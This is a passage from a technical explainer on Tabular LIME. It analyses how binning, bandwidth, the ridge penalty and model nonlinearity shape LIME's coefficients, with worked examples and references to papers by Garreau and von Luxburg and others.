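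In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect on ten features. They drew each coordinate of the training data uniformly from −10 to 10 and ran LIME 100 times on the same linear model and the same centrally placed instance, with 5,000 samples per run. Increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero, which matched the formula. They call this undesirable because changing the bins should not erase a meaningful feature.

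With five bins and ten independent features, a randomly chosen instance has about an 89 per cent chance of falling in the middle bin of at least one feature, which then vanishes from the explanation. On average, two features vanish this way, though all ten rarely do.

An even number of bins prevents exact cancellation only when the data are symmetric. If a feature follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, as waiting times often do after rescaling, the third quarter of the data, from the median to the upper quartile, also has a mean of exactly 1. LIME's truncated Gaussians shift the bin means a little, so with the default settings and a large training table the factors for the four bins are about −1.25, −0.79, −0.09 and 2.13. The instances in the third bin, a quarter of the total, therefore get a bar of almost no length for this feature. The bar's sign is also opposite to the coefficient's,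 although these instances lie above the median.

### Switching a feature off with the bandwidth

The bandwidth cannot cause any of this in default LIME, because it cancels out of $v_j$. It can in the version that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed in *Explaining the Explainer*, where a sample's weight depends on its true distance from the instance. There the factor is $-\theta_j/(\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j))$, and $\theta_j$ is zero when the two edges of the bin, $q_{j-}$ and $q_{j+}$, lie equally far from $\tilde\mu_j$, the centre of the reweighted Gaussian. In other words, $\tilde\mu_j$ must equal the bin's midpoint $M_j = (q_{j-} + q_{j+})/2$. Substituting the formula for $\tilde\mu_j$ and solving for $\nu^2$ gives the critical value

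$$V_{\text{crit}} = \sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi_j - q_{j-} - q_{j+}}{q_{j-} + q_{j+} - 2\mu_j} = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi_j - M_j}{M_j - \mu_j}.$$

Since $\nu^2$ is positive, a critical bandwidth exists only if the midpoint lies strictly between the feature's mean $\mu_j$ and the instance's value $\xi_j$. In that case, $\tilde\mu_j$ passes the midpoint as it moves from $\xi_j$ towards $\mu_j$ with increasing bandwidth. The outermost bins of a Gaussian are unbounded and have no midpoint, so a feature whose value falls in one of them cannot vanish this way. With four bins, about 24 per cent of a feature's values have a critical bandwidth.

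The following figures are for a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope 1, at an instance value of 0.5, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Weighted mean inside the bin | Weighted mean outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.69 (critical) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.71 | −0.23 |

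Changing the bandwidth mostly changes the mean of the samples outside the bin. The value 0.5 lies closer to the upper edge of its bin, so at a small bandwidth the only outside samples with noticeable weight are those just above that edge. Their mean is higher than the mean of the samples inside. A larger bandwidth also gives noticeable weight to the many samples below the bin, which lower the outside mean. At the critical bandwidth, the two means are equal.

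Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, for which LIME had returned coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at bandwidth $\nu = 1$. When they changed only the bandwidth, to 0.53, the second coefficient shrank to around zero. The first stayed clearly away from zero, so the bandwidth was not simply too small for the regression to work.

Default LIME is immune because, on any one feature, its weights treat all samples outside the instance's bin alike, so the bandwidth cannot shift their mean. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a different reason, that their earlier paper gave every bin the same Gaussian parameters. But their formulas support the explanation based on weights, because the bandwidth cancels in the corollary for default LIME whatever the bin means are, including when they come from a single Gaussian.

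### Across a bin edge

With four bins on the evenly spread feature, the factors from the lowest bin to the highest are −10, −3.33, 3.33 and 10. For a slope of 2, an instance value of −0.1 gives a coefficient of −6.67, and a value of 0.1 gives +6.67. LIME therefore assigns the feature opposite effects at these two points, although the black box's output rises by only 0.4 between them. Taking more samples will not bring the two explanations closer together.

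For a linear black box, the sign changes only once along the range, at the edge where the bin means cross their overall average. On symmetric data with four bins, this edge is the median, where the data are often densest. In the exponential example, it is the upper quartile.

Garreau and von Luxburg conclude from the sign change that LIME violates *demand monotonicity*, the requirement that a feature's attribution should not fall when the feature's value rises, if the model's output increases with that feature. This conclusion does not follow for default LIME and a linear model. Higher bins have higher means, so the factors rise from bin to bin, as they do from −10 to 10 above, even though the bar showing the attribution gets shorter and then longer again.

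The version with true distances does break the requirement. In the Gaussian example at $\nu = 1$, the factor falls from 0.40 at a value of 0.1 to 0.13 at 0.5, and reaches zero at the bin's upper edge. Just past that edge, it jumps to about 1.16.

### Inside a bin

For any black box, default LIME's limit explanation does not change between bin edges, because LIME uses the instance only through its bins. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, trained on a table of wine measurements. They explained one instance, then others drawn from the same bins on every feature, and found no differences between the explanations beyond sampling noise.

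With ten features and four bins each, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations of bins, and each has its own limit explanation. If the black box is linear, each coefficient depends only on its own feature's bin, so a list of 40 numbers, four for each feature, contains every coefficient that LIME can approach.

This makes explanations stable under small changes to an instance, as long as it stays within its bins. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the jumps at the bin edges may explain why other researchers found LIME's explanations unstable for nearly identical inputs.

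A surrogate that is the same throughout a rectangle of bins cannot match a black box that varies inside it. For a linear $f$, the surrogate's value at the instance approaches $f(m^*)$, where $m^*$ collects the means of the instance's bins. It therefore misses the prediction by

$$f(\xi) - f(m^*) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j(\xi_j - m_j^*).$$

In the running example, the error is 4.5 at $(1, 9)$ and has the same size but the opposite sign at $(4, 6)$. It reaches 7.5 at two corners of the rectangle and is zero only where the differences cancel, such as at the centre.

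*Explaining the Explainer* has a corresponding result for weights based on true distance, its Corollary 3.1. With high probability, the surrogate's value at the instance lies close to

$$f(\tilde\mu) - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{a_j\theta_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

This is again $f$ at the means inside the bins, since the weighted mean there is $\tilde\mu_j - \theta_j/\alpha_j$. Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their experiment 100 times with $10x_1 - 10x_2$, and the errors clustered around the predicted value, well away from zero.

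They suggest that this error may hint at how reliable an explanation is. For a linear model, it is a poor guide to the coefficients. The error is zero for an instance at the centre of its bins, yet LIME ranks that instance's features in the same wrong order as for $(1, 9)$. In the Gaussian example, reducing the bandwidth to 0.1 brings the surrogate within 0.013 of the black box at the instance, but the coefficient is −0.23 even though the slope is 1.

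### Right about the range, wrong about the slope

One defense of LIME is that its coefficient was never meant to be a slope. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) argues that the choice of interpretable features determines which question an explanation answers. Consistent with this, *bLIMEy* (2019), a paper on building explainers like LIME from interchangeable parts, describes the goal of Tabular LIME as measuring the effect of changing the ranges in which the instance lies.

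Suppose a linear model adds a fixed amount to a flat's predicted price for every square metre. If a flat is among the smallest quarter, LIME gives its floor area a negative bar. The sign is correct as a comparison between size ranges, because the model predicts lower prices for flats of this size than for larger ones. But an owner who reads the bar as a slope would wrongly conclude that a smaller flat would sell for more.

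The same reply defends the sign of a bar, but it only partly defends a factor of zero. With five bins and a slope of 2, moving an instance from the middle bin to each of the others changes the average output by −16, −8, 8 and 16. These changes average to zero, so the middle range neither raises nor lowers the output relative to the rest. The Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is also zero when the feature is exactly at its mean, and negative on one side of it. But LIME's factor is zero across the whole bin, which holds a fifth of the data here, and whether any bin has a zero factor depends on the number of bins. Someone who uses the chart to find out which features the model relies on would take the missing bar to mean that the feature is irrelevant, although it can move the output by 16 in either direction.

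### Checks before trusting a short bar

The quickest check is to compute $v_j$ from the bin means, because it needs no queries to the black box. The means of the training values in the bins are a good first approximation, though in the exponential example they give $v_j = 0$ for the third bin instead of −0.09. If $v_j$ is small compared with its values in the feature's other bins, one can infer little about $a_j$ from a short bar. If $v_j$ is negative, the bar and the slope have opposite signs. Dividing the coefficient by a $v_j$ close to zero mostly magnifies sampling noise.

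A second check is to run LIME again with a different number of bins. If a feature's bar disappears at five bins and returns at six, the model uses that feature. Trying both odd and even numbers is best, because on symmetric data the cancellation in the middle of the range occurs only with odd numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend more, thinner bins to users who believe the instance's exact value matters. Thinner bins reduce the surrogate's error at the instance and the jumps at the bin edges, but a feature near its average still gets a coefficient near zero.

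The last check is to run LIME without bins, using the package's `discretize_continuous` setting, and compare the results. A linear surrogate then shows the importance of the raw features rather than the effect of ranges, according to *LIMEtree* (2020), a paper on surrogates built from decision trees. If a feature has a short bar in the binned version but a substantial coefficient in the unbinned one, its bin is probably the reason for the short bar. The two sets of coefficients have different units, so their sizes are not comparable, and opposite signs don't necessarily mean that either run has failed. *LIMEtree* also warns that the procedure becomes fragile without bins. According to *bLIMEy*, locality then depends entirely on the distance weights and on sampling around the instance, and the samples still spread widely because LIME takes each feature's variance from the whole data set.

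## When does LIME return the model's own coefficients?

LIME returns the exact coefficients of a linear black box if its surrogate uses the features instead of bins and the fit has no ridge penalty. This takes only $d + 1$ samples. The package can leave out the bins, but it rescales the features and keeps the penalty, and both change the numbers on the chart.

### Zero error on every sample

Without bins or a penalty, LIME minimises

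$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - w_0 - w_1 x_{i1} - \dots - w_d x_{id} \right)^2.$$

If $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, then choosing $w_0 = b$ and $w_j = a_j$ makes every term zero. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the true coefficients minimise it.

Any other minimiser would also have zero error on every sample, so the differences $u_0 = w_0 - b$ and $u_j = w_j - a_j$ would satisfy $u_0 + u_1x_{i1} + \dots + u_dx_{id} = 0$ for every $i$. Since these differences would not all be zero, the samples would all lie on one hyperplane, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. The true coefficients are therefore the only minimiser as long as the samples do not all lie on one hyperplane.

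With $d + 1$ samples from a continuous distribution, this holds with probability one. The first $d$ samples determine a hyperplane, and the last falls on it with probability zero. The weights can be any positive numbers, because a weight times zero error is zero.

Three of the samples listed earlier for $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$ were $(4.2, 5.6)$, $(0.9, -7.2)$ and $(-3.1, 6.8)$, with outputs 2.8, 9.0 and −13.0. A surrogate with no error on them must satisfy

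$$\begin{aligned} w_0 + 4.2w_1 + 5.6w_2 &= 2.8\\ w_0 + 0.9w_1 - 7.2w_2 &= 9.0\\ w_0 - 3.1w_1 + 6.8w_2 &= -13.0. \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second and third equations separately from the first gives $3.3w_1 + 12.8w_2 = -6.2$ and $7.3w_1 - 1.2w_2 = 15.8$. The only solution is $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, which gives $w_0 = 0$.

With bins, the same three samples become $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The surrogate again fits all three outputs exactly, but its coefficients are 15.8 and −6.2, far from the binned limit of 6.67 and −10. They differ because $f$ still varies among samples with the same zeros and ones. The points $(4.2, 5.6)$ and $(0.5, 9.5)$ both fall in the same bins as the instance, but their outputs are 2.8 and −8.5. Among samples that share neither bin with the instance, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 13. This variation acts as noise in the binned regression,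 and averaging it out takes many samples.

### What the package does without bins

With `discretize_continuous=False`, the package's source file, *lime tabular*, draws each feature's values from a normal distribution with the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of its training column. Also setting `sample_around_instance=True` centres the draws on the instance instead. The code does not truncate the draws to the range of the data, and in the running example about 8 per cent of the values for each feature fall outside the range from −10 to 10.

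The code queries $f$ on the original values, but it fits the surrogate to the standardised values $x'_j = (x_j - m_j)/s_j$. Substituting $x_j = m_j + s_jx'_j$ into the linear model gives

$$f(x) = \Big(b + \sum_j a_jm_j\Big) + \sum_j a_js_j\,x'_j,$$

so LIME reports $a_js_j$, the change in output when $x_j$ rises by one standard deviation. Both features in the example have a standard deviation of 5.77, so the coefficients are 11.55 and −5.77 before any penalty. Dividing by 5.77 gives back 2 and −1.

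Unlike the binned factor $v_j$, the factor $s_j$ is positive and the same for every instance, so a relevant feature's coefficient keeps its sign and cannot vanish in the middle of the feature's range. Ranking features by $a_js_j$ can still give a different order from ranking them by the raw slopes if the features have different spreads. But $a_js_j$ does not depend on units, so it is often a more sensible basis for ranking.

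LIME can also recover a linear model's coefficients with other samplers. The R version of the package, lime, by default draws unbinned features from a smoothed version of the training distribution. This changes which points LIME queries, but the same coefficients still fit them.

Sparse tables, which store only non-zero entries, are an exception. *lime tabular* never bins them, and it varies only the features that are non-zero in the instance. It also multiplies feature values by $s_j$ instead of dividing by it. For a linear model, it therefore returns $a_j/s_j$ if feature $j$ is non-zero in the instance, and zero otherwise, however large $a_j$ is.

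Feature selection also prevents exact recovery. By default, LIME keeps at most ten features. If a table has more columns, the dropped features still affect the model's outputs, and their effect becomes noise in the surrogate's fit. Requesting all $d$ features avoids this.

### What the ridge penalty takes away

Let $\tilde a_j = a_js_j$, and let $S$ be the weighted scatter matrix of the standardised samples,

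$$S = \sum_{i=1}^n \pi_i (x'_i - \bar x')(x'_i - \bar x')^\top,$$

where $\bar x'$ is their weighted mean. The penalty applies to the slopes but not to the intercept. Solving for the intercept first and then setting the gradient to zero gives $(S + \lambda I)w = S\tilde a$, or

$$w - \tilde a = -\lambda (S + \lambda I)^{-1}\tilde a.$$

If the features are uncorrelated in the weighted sample, each coefficient shrinks by the factor $S_{jj}/(S_{jj} + \lambda)$.

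The bias is large when there are few samples. For the three samples above, with equal weights and $\lambda = 1$, the coefficients are 5.26 and −4.83 instead of 11.55 and −5.77. The penalty shrinks the first by 54 per cent and the second by 16 per cent, because the three samples vary less in $x_1$ than in $x_2$. With the default 5,000 samples, $S_{jj}$ is about 786 for the instance $(1, 9)$, and both coefficients shrink by 0.13 per cent.

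The bias can return when the instance is unusual. LIME draws its samples around the training mean, so an instance far from the mean has few samples nearby, and their weights are tiny. For a row four standard deviations above the mean on both features, the instance, which is one of the 5,000 samples, would have a weight of 1. The other 4,999 would have a total weight of about 1.4, and LIME would report coefficients of roughly 6 and −1. Sampling around the instance solves this. The user can also remove the penalty by passing an ordinary linear regression as `model_regressor`.

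Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, prove that LIME without bins recovers a linear model's coefficients as the number of samples grows, even with weights and a penalty of 1. They assume Gaussian samples around the instance, no rescaling and a model with no constant term. They advise using many samples, but this is necessary only because of the penalty. They also list LIME's weights among the things that distort its coefficients. For a linear black box without bins, the weights do this only by changing how much the penalty shrinks each one.

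### A continuous LIME and averaged gradients

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a simplified version that they call C-LIME, short for Continuous LIME. It draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the instance, with covariance matrix $C$, and fits a linear model with no bins, weights or penalty. For any $f$ with finite moments, its slopes approach

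$$w = C^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(x, f(x)).$$

This is the usual least-squares formula with expectations in place of averages. If $f$ is linear, the covariance is $Ca$, so the limit is $a$.

Agarwal and colleagues compare C-LIME with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient of $f$ over random points near the instance. SmoothGrad needs access to gradients, whereas C-LIME needs only outputs, but with the same Gaussian they have the same limit. In one dimension, the reason is integration by parts. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $x - \xi$ gives $-\sigma^2$ times the density's derivative, so

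$$\mathbb{E}[(x - \xi)f(x)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(x)].$$

The left-hand side is the covariance between $x$ and $f(x)$, and dividing it by $\sigma^2$ gives the average gradient. The version for several features is called Stein's lemma.

For a linear black box, Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the explanation is proportional to the coefficients $a$, but the factor is exactly 1. Their proof also covers models of the form $g(a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b)$, such as logistic regression, where the factor can differ from 1. If $f$ is the logistic function of $2x_1 - x_2$ and the instance is $(1, 2)$, samples very close to the instance give slopes near 0.5 and −0.25. These are a quarter of the coefficients inside the function, with the same signs, ranking and ratio.

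C-LIME's limit also moves smoothly with the instance, unlike the binned limit, which jumps at bin edges. If the gradient of $f$ never exceeds $G$ in length, moving the instance by one unit changes the limit by at most $G/\sigma$. (Agarwal and colleagues print half this bound, but $f(x) = |x|$ violates it near zero.)

For a finite number of samples, they prove that C-LIME comes within $\varepsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

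$$n \geq K\,\frac{d\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\left(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\ \varepsilon\sigma^3/\|\xi\|,\ \|\xi\|,\ 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}$$

for some constant $K$. The theorem assumes that $f$ stays between −1 and 1, which rules out every linear model except a constant, since a slope eventually takes the output past any bound. The length of $\xi$ appears because the proof uses a regression without an intercept. In a fit with an intercept, moving the origin leaves the slopes unchanged.

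In practice, far fewer samples were enough. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues compared C-LIME with SmoothGrad on small neural networks trained on simulated data (2 features), company bankruptcies (15 features) and online shopping sessions (11 features). The two sets of explanations had largely converged by about 100 samples.

### Switching features off instead

A method can perturb an instance by adding continuous noise to it, or by keeping some of its values and setting the rest to zero. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) compares the two as ways to approximate a black box near an instance. It proposes a sanity check called *model recovery*: if the black box belongs to the same class as the surrogate, some choice of noise of the type the method uses should make the surrogate equal to the black box.

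LIME returns a linear model's own coefficients when it perturbs the input with additive continuous noise, but not when it switches features off, because the surrogate then receives only zeros and ones marking which values LIME kept. For example, at $\xi = (1, 9)$, the model $2x_1 - x_2$ outputs 2 when LIME keeps only $x_1$, −9 when it keeps only $x_2$, −7 when it keeps both and 0 when it keeps neither. The surrogate fits all four outputs with coefficients 2 and −9, which are $a_j\xi_j$ rather than $a_j$. Default Tabular LIME, which bins the features, gives different coefficients, 6.67 and −10, so Han and colleagues' result for "LIME" does not describe the package's default for tables.

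They suggest giving the surrogate the perturbed values instead of the zeros and ones. The same four queries then give the coefficients 2 and −1. But if $\xi_j = 0$, switching feature $j$ off changes nothing, so no number of queries will reveal $a_j$. Even a non-zero value may not help if the function oscillates. For $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and $\xi = 1$, the output is zero whether LIME keeps the value or sets it to zero.

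Han and colleagues tested this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features in World Health Organization data. Across 100 test points, SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME and Kernel SHAP returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. Logistic regressions trained on home-loan data gave similar results. Han and colleagues did not include C-LIME in this test, though their argument covers it.

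They also prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that an explanation accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in some other neighbourhood by at least the distance between $f$ and the closest surrogate. For a linear black box that distance is zero, so one set of coefficients can be right everywhere.

### Can the user tell that the model is linear?

Exact recovery is useful only to someone who has reason to think the black box is linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about a complex model unless we can assume that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. The coefficients 2 and −1 could also come from a curved function with the same linear fit.

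The surrogate's error also helps the user judge whether $f$ is linear, provided there are more than $d + 1$ samples. With exactly $d + 1$, a surrogate without a penalty fits any black box perfectly. A near-perfect fit to thousands of samples is good evidence that $f$ is linear where the samples carry weight, though $f$ may be nonlinear elsewhere. The package reports this fit as $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate explains.

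Without bins, LIME's $R^2$ for a linear black box is almost exactly 1. With bins, it is about 0.2 in the running example, so a low $R^2$ from binned LIME does not mean that the black box is nonlinear. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports a median $R^2$ of 0.545 for unbinned LIME on a random forest that predicts income. That is far too low for a linear model, so the coefficients summarise a nonlinear function.

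### A slope in place of a range

Without bins, the label "0.00 < x_1 <= 5.00" becomes simply "x_1", and the user gets a slope instead of a statement about a range. For a linear black box, the chart is also the same for every row, apart from the small effect of the penalty. A large flat and a small one get the same bar for floor area, so the chart cannot explain why the model gave one of them a low price. The user can get that explanation by multiplying each coefficient by the instance's standardised value:

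$$a_js_j \cdot \frac{\xi_j - m_j}{s_j} = a_j(\xi_j - m_j).$$

For independent features, this is the Shapley value.

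## What remains of the guarantee when the model is not linear?

LIME's coefficients settle near fixed values for every bounded black box, linear or not, but this convergence does not make the values easy to interpret. If the black box is linear, the limit for feature $j$ is $a_jv_j$, and dividing by $v_j$ gives the slope. A nonlinear black box has no single slope to recover. The only interpretation that holds in both cases is $\beta_j = F_j^{\text{in}} - F_j^{\text{out}}$, the weighted average output over samples that share the instance's bin on feature $j$ minus the weighted average over the rest. How much this difference reveals about the black box near $\xi$ depends on the form of $f$.

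### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a mild departure from linearity. Its log-odds, $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, are linear in the features. Its probability is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b)}},$$

an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. LIME normally explains this probability, so the formula $a_jv_j$ does not apply to logistic regression, even though people often call it a linear model. Convergence is never in doubt, since a probability is always bounded.

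Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between −10 and 10 and split into four bins, and its log-odds are $a_1x_1$. If LIME explained the log-odds, its coefficient would be $10a_1$ in the top bin and $3.33a_1$ in the bin from 0 to 5. Averaging the probability over LIME's truncated Gaussians gives much smaller coefficients.

| Slope $a_1$ | Log-odds, top bin | Probability, top bin | Log-odds, bin 0 to 5 | Probability, bin 0 to 5 |
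|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.67 | 33.3 | 0.66 |

Multiplying the slope by 100 makes the top bin's bar less than three times as long. The coefficient cannot exceed 2/3, because the probability averages at most 1 in the top bin and, by symmetry, at least 1/3 over the other three bins.

The constant $b$, which drops out for a linear black box, also matters here. With $a_1 = 1$, the log-odds coefficients are 10 in the top bin and −3.33 in the bin from −5 to 0, whatever $b$ is. The probability coefficients change with $b$:

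| Constant $b$ | Top bin | Bin −5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At $b = 10$ the model's predicted probability is almost 0 or 1 over most of the range, so both bars nearly vanish. The second column of coefficients also changes sign. The bins alone determine where the sign flips for a linear black box, but a shift in the base rate can move that point for logistic regression.

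With several features, the other terms shift the log-odds much as $b$ does, so the coefficient LIME gives one feature depends on the model's coefficients for the others. C-LIME avoids part of this problem because it preserves the ratios between a logistic regression's coefficients.

A user who suspects the model is a logistic regression can convert each probability $P$ to $\log(P/(1-P))$ and have LIME explain that number as a regression output. If it is, the black box is now linear, and the coefficients approach $a_jv_j$ again. The conversion fails when the software rounds a probability to exactly 0 or 1. LIME's bars are also then in log-odds, which many readers find harder to use than probabilities.

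### What carries over

Part of the guarantee holds well beyond linear models. The smallest step beyond linearity is to *additive* models, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, in which each feature contributes through its own function. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficient $\beta_j$ for such a model depends only on $f_j$. It equals the mean of $f_j$ in the instance's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins. The bandwidth cancels, as it does for a linear model.

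Even with a clean split, the coefficient does not give the slope. Suppose $f_1(x_1) = x_1^2$ on the evenly spread feature. Instances with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$ both get a coefficient of −33.3, although the curve has slope 2 at the first and −2 at the second. The coefficient is negative because, across the range, outputs are lower when $x_1$ is near zero than when it is far from zero.

The limit explanation is also linear in $f$. If a black box is the sum of two functions, its limit explanation is the sum of their limit explanations. The explanation of a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, is therefore the average of the trees' explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the rule, up to sampling noise, on two bump-shaped functions and their sum. They use it to build formulas for complicated models from simple pieces.

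Linearity also limits how far a small change in the black box can move the explanation. Their Proposition 2 gives, for any two bounded functions $f$ and $g$,

$$\|\beta^f - \beta^g\| \leq \frac{\sqrt{d(9d + 4p^2)}\;e^{1/(2\nu^2)}}{p-1}\,\sup_x |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

With ten features, four bins and $\nu^2 = 7.5$, the factor in the bound is about 14. If two classifiers never differ by more than 0.01 in probability, their limit explanations lie within 0.14 of each other. For a single bar, the difference of averages gives a tighter bound of 0.02, because each average can change by at most 0.01. Both bounds depend on the largest gap between the classifiers anywhere in the range of the table, including at combinations of values that no row contains.

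Perhaps the most useful result is that $\beta_j = 0$ whenever $f$ is bounded and does not use feature $j$. Because LIME draws the features independently, a sample's bin on feature $j$ is then unrelated to the output of $f$, and the two averages are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a nonlinear model of wine quality that did not use the last six features, and LIME's coefficients for those six scattered around zero.

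As with a linear black box, a coefficient of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature, and interactions are now another possible cause. Consider $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and the instance $(1, 9)$. For any product of one-feature functions, the two averages share the factors that belong to the other features, so the formula becomes

$$\beta_j = \left(f_j^{\text{in}} - f_j^{\text{out}}\right)\prod_{k \neq j}\tilde f_k,$$

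where $f_j^{\text{in}}$ and $f_j^{\text{out}}$ are the means of $f_j$ inside and outside the instance's bin, and $\tilde f_k$ is the weighted mean of $f_k$ over all samples. With $\nu^2 = 1.5$, the weighted means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.225 and 0.675. This gives $\beta_1 = 3.33 \cdot 0.675 = 2.25$ and $\beta_2 = 10 \cdot 0.225 = 2.25$. The slopes at the instance are 9 and 1.

As the bandwidth grows, both weighted means tend to zero and both features disappear from the explanation, even though $f$ depends only on them. The default bandwidth grows with the number of columns, so adding columns is enough to cause this. With eight extra columns that $f$ ignores, both coefficients fall from 2.25 to 0.42. At 5,000 samples, the standard deviation between runs is roughly 0.7 for the first coefficient and 1.3 for the second, so the chart would show mostly noise.

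### A bump on the other side of the table

A decision tree divides the range of the data into rectangles and returns a constant on each. The tree is therefore a weighted sum of functions that equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside, and LIME's explanation of the tree is the sum of its explanations of those functions, with the same weights.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the explanation of one rectangle $A$ that lies inside a single *cell*, meaning a combination of one bin per feature. Let $I(A)$ be the probability that a sample drawn in that cell lands in $A$, and let $D$ be the number of features on which $\xi$ lies in a different bin from $A$. With $q = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$ and $pc = 1 + (p-1)q$ as before,

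$$\beta_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{I(A)\,q^{D}}{(pc)^{d-1}} & \text{if } \xi \text{ shares the bin of } A \text{ on feature } j,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{I(A)\,q^{D-1}}{(p-1)(pc)^{d-1}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line can be large even when $\xi$ is far from $A$, because one shared bin is enough. Let $A$ be the whole cell in which both features lie between 5 and 10, with $\nu^2 = 1.5$:

| Instance | $f(\xi)$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
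|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (9, −9) | 0 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| (−9, −9) | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

At $(9, -9)$ the nearest point with a non-zero output is 14 units away, so no small change to either feature affects the output. Feature 1's bar is nevertheless 72 per cent as long as it is inside the rectangle. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with the LIME package and a tree trained on a bump. The first feature still had a high coefficient at two instances that were far from the bump but aligned with it on that feature.

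They do not consider this desirable and suggest weights that depend on true distances as a possible remedy. The bar at $(9, -9)$ is defensible as a statement about ranges, because the output averaged over all values of $x_2$ is higher when $x_1$ is between 5 and 10. But that average does not explain why the model returned 0 for this row.

Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible in high dimension, because alignments become less common. For rectangles that are narrow on every feature, the artefacts do become invisible under their formula, but so does the correct explanation. With ten features and $\nu^2 = 7.5$, the denominator $(pc)^{d-1}$ is about 168,000, so even an instance inside the rectangle gets bars of at most 0.000006.

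In a shallow tree, by contrast, a leaf at depth three restricts at most three features and spans the whole range of the others. If the rectangle above restricts only $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a table with ten columns, the first coefficient is 0.26 for an instance inside it and 0.25 for the distant instance that shares only the first bin. The wider default bandwidth has removed most of the already small difference between them.

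Models built from Gaussian kernels behave in much the same way. Each is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, $\exp(-\|x - \zeta\|^2/(2\gamma^2))$, with centre $\zeta$ and width $\gamma$. Each bump is a product of one-feature functions, so the product formula applies. When the bump is much narrower than the bins, its factor for feature $j$ usually has a noticeable mean only in the bin that contains $\zeta_j$. In a test with $\gamma = 1$ and ten bins on each of two features, Garreau and von Luxburg found tiny explanations far from the centre, except at instances that shared a bin with it.

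The formulas matched LIME's average coefficients for wide Gaussian kernels in 10 and 20 dimensions, and for depth-three trees fitted to the sum of the features and to the sum of their squares. The weakness is in what LIME's limit measures, so drawing more samples would not help.

### When the bandwidth decides the sign

The bandwidth cancels only when $f$ is additive. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times at each of several bandwidths on a kernel regressor trained on the wine data. The third feature's coefficient was negative at some bandwidths and positive at others. They call this worrying, because a coefficient large enough to appear on the chart could have either sign.

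An interaction between two features is enough to make the sign of a LIME coefficient depend on the bandwidth. Take $f(x) = x_1(x_2 - 2)$ at $\xi = (1, 9)$, where raising $x_1$ by 1 raises the output by 7. By the product formula, $\beta_1 = 3.33(\tilde m_2 - 2)$, where $\tilde m_2$ is the weighted mean of $x_2$. At a tiny bandwidth, nearly all the weight falls on samples in the same bins as $\xi$, so $\tilde m_2$ is close to 7.5 and $\beta_1$ is about 18.3. At a large bandwidth, $\tilde m_2$ is close to 0 and $\beta_1$ is about $-6.7$.

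| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Weighted mean of $x_2$ | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| 1.06 (package default for two columns) | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| very large | 0 | −6.7 |

With the package's default setting, LIME shows $x_1$ as lowering the output, although the output rises with $x_1$ at every point in the same bins as the instance. The bar for $x_1$ is negative because it reflects the average over the whole table, where $x_2$ is usually below 2.

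A small bandwidth would make the comparison properly local. As $\nu$ tends to zero, $\beta_j$ approaches the average output in the instance's cell minus the average over cells that differ from it only on feature $j$. But with ten features and four bins each, only about one sample in a million falls in the instance's cell, so 5,000 samples would give LIME almost nothing to compare.

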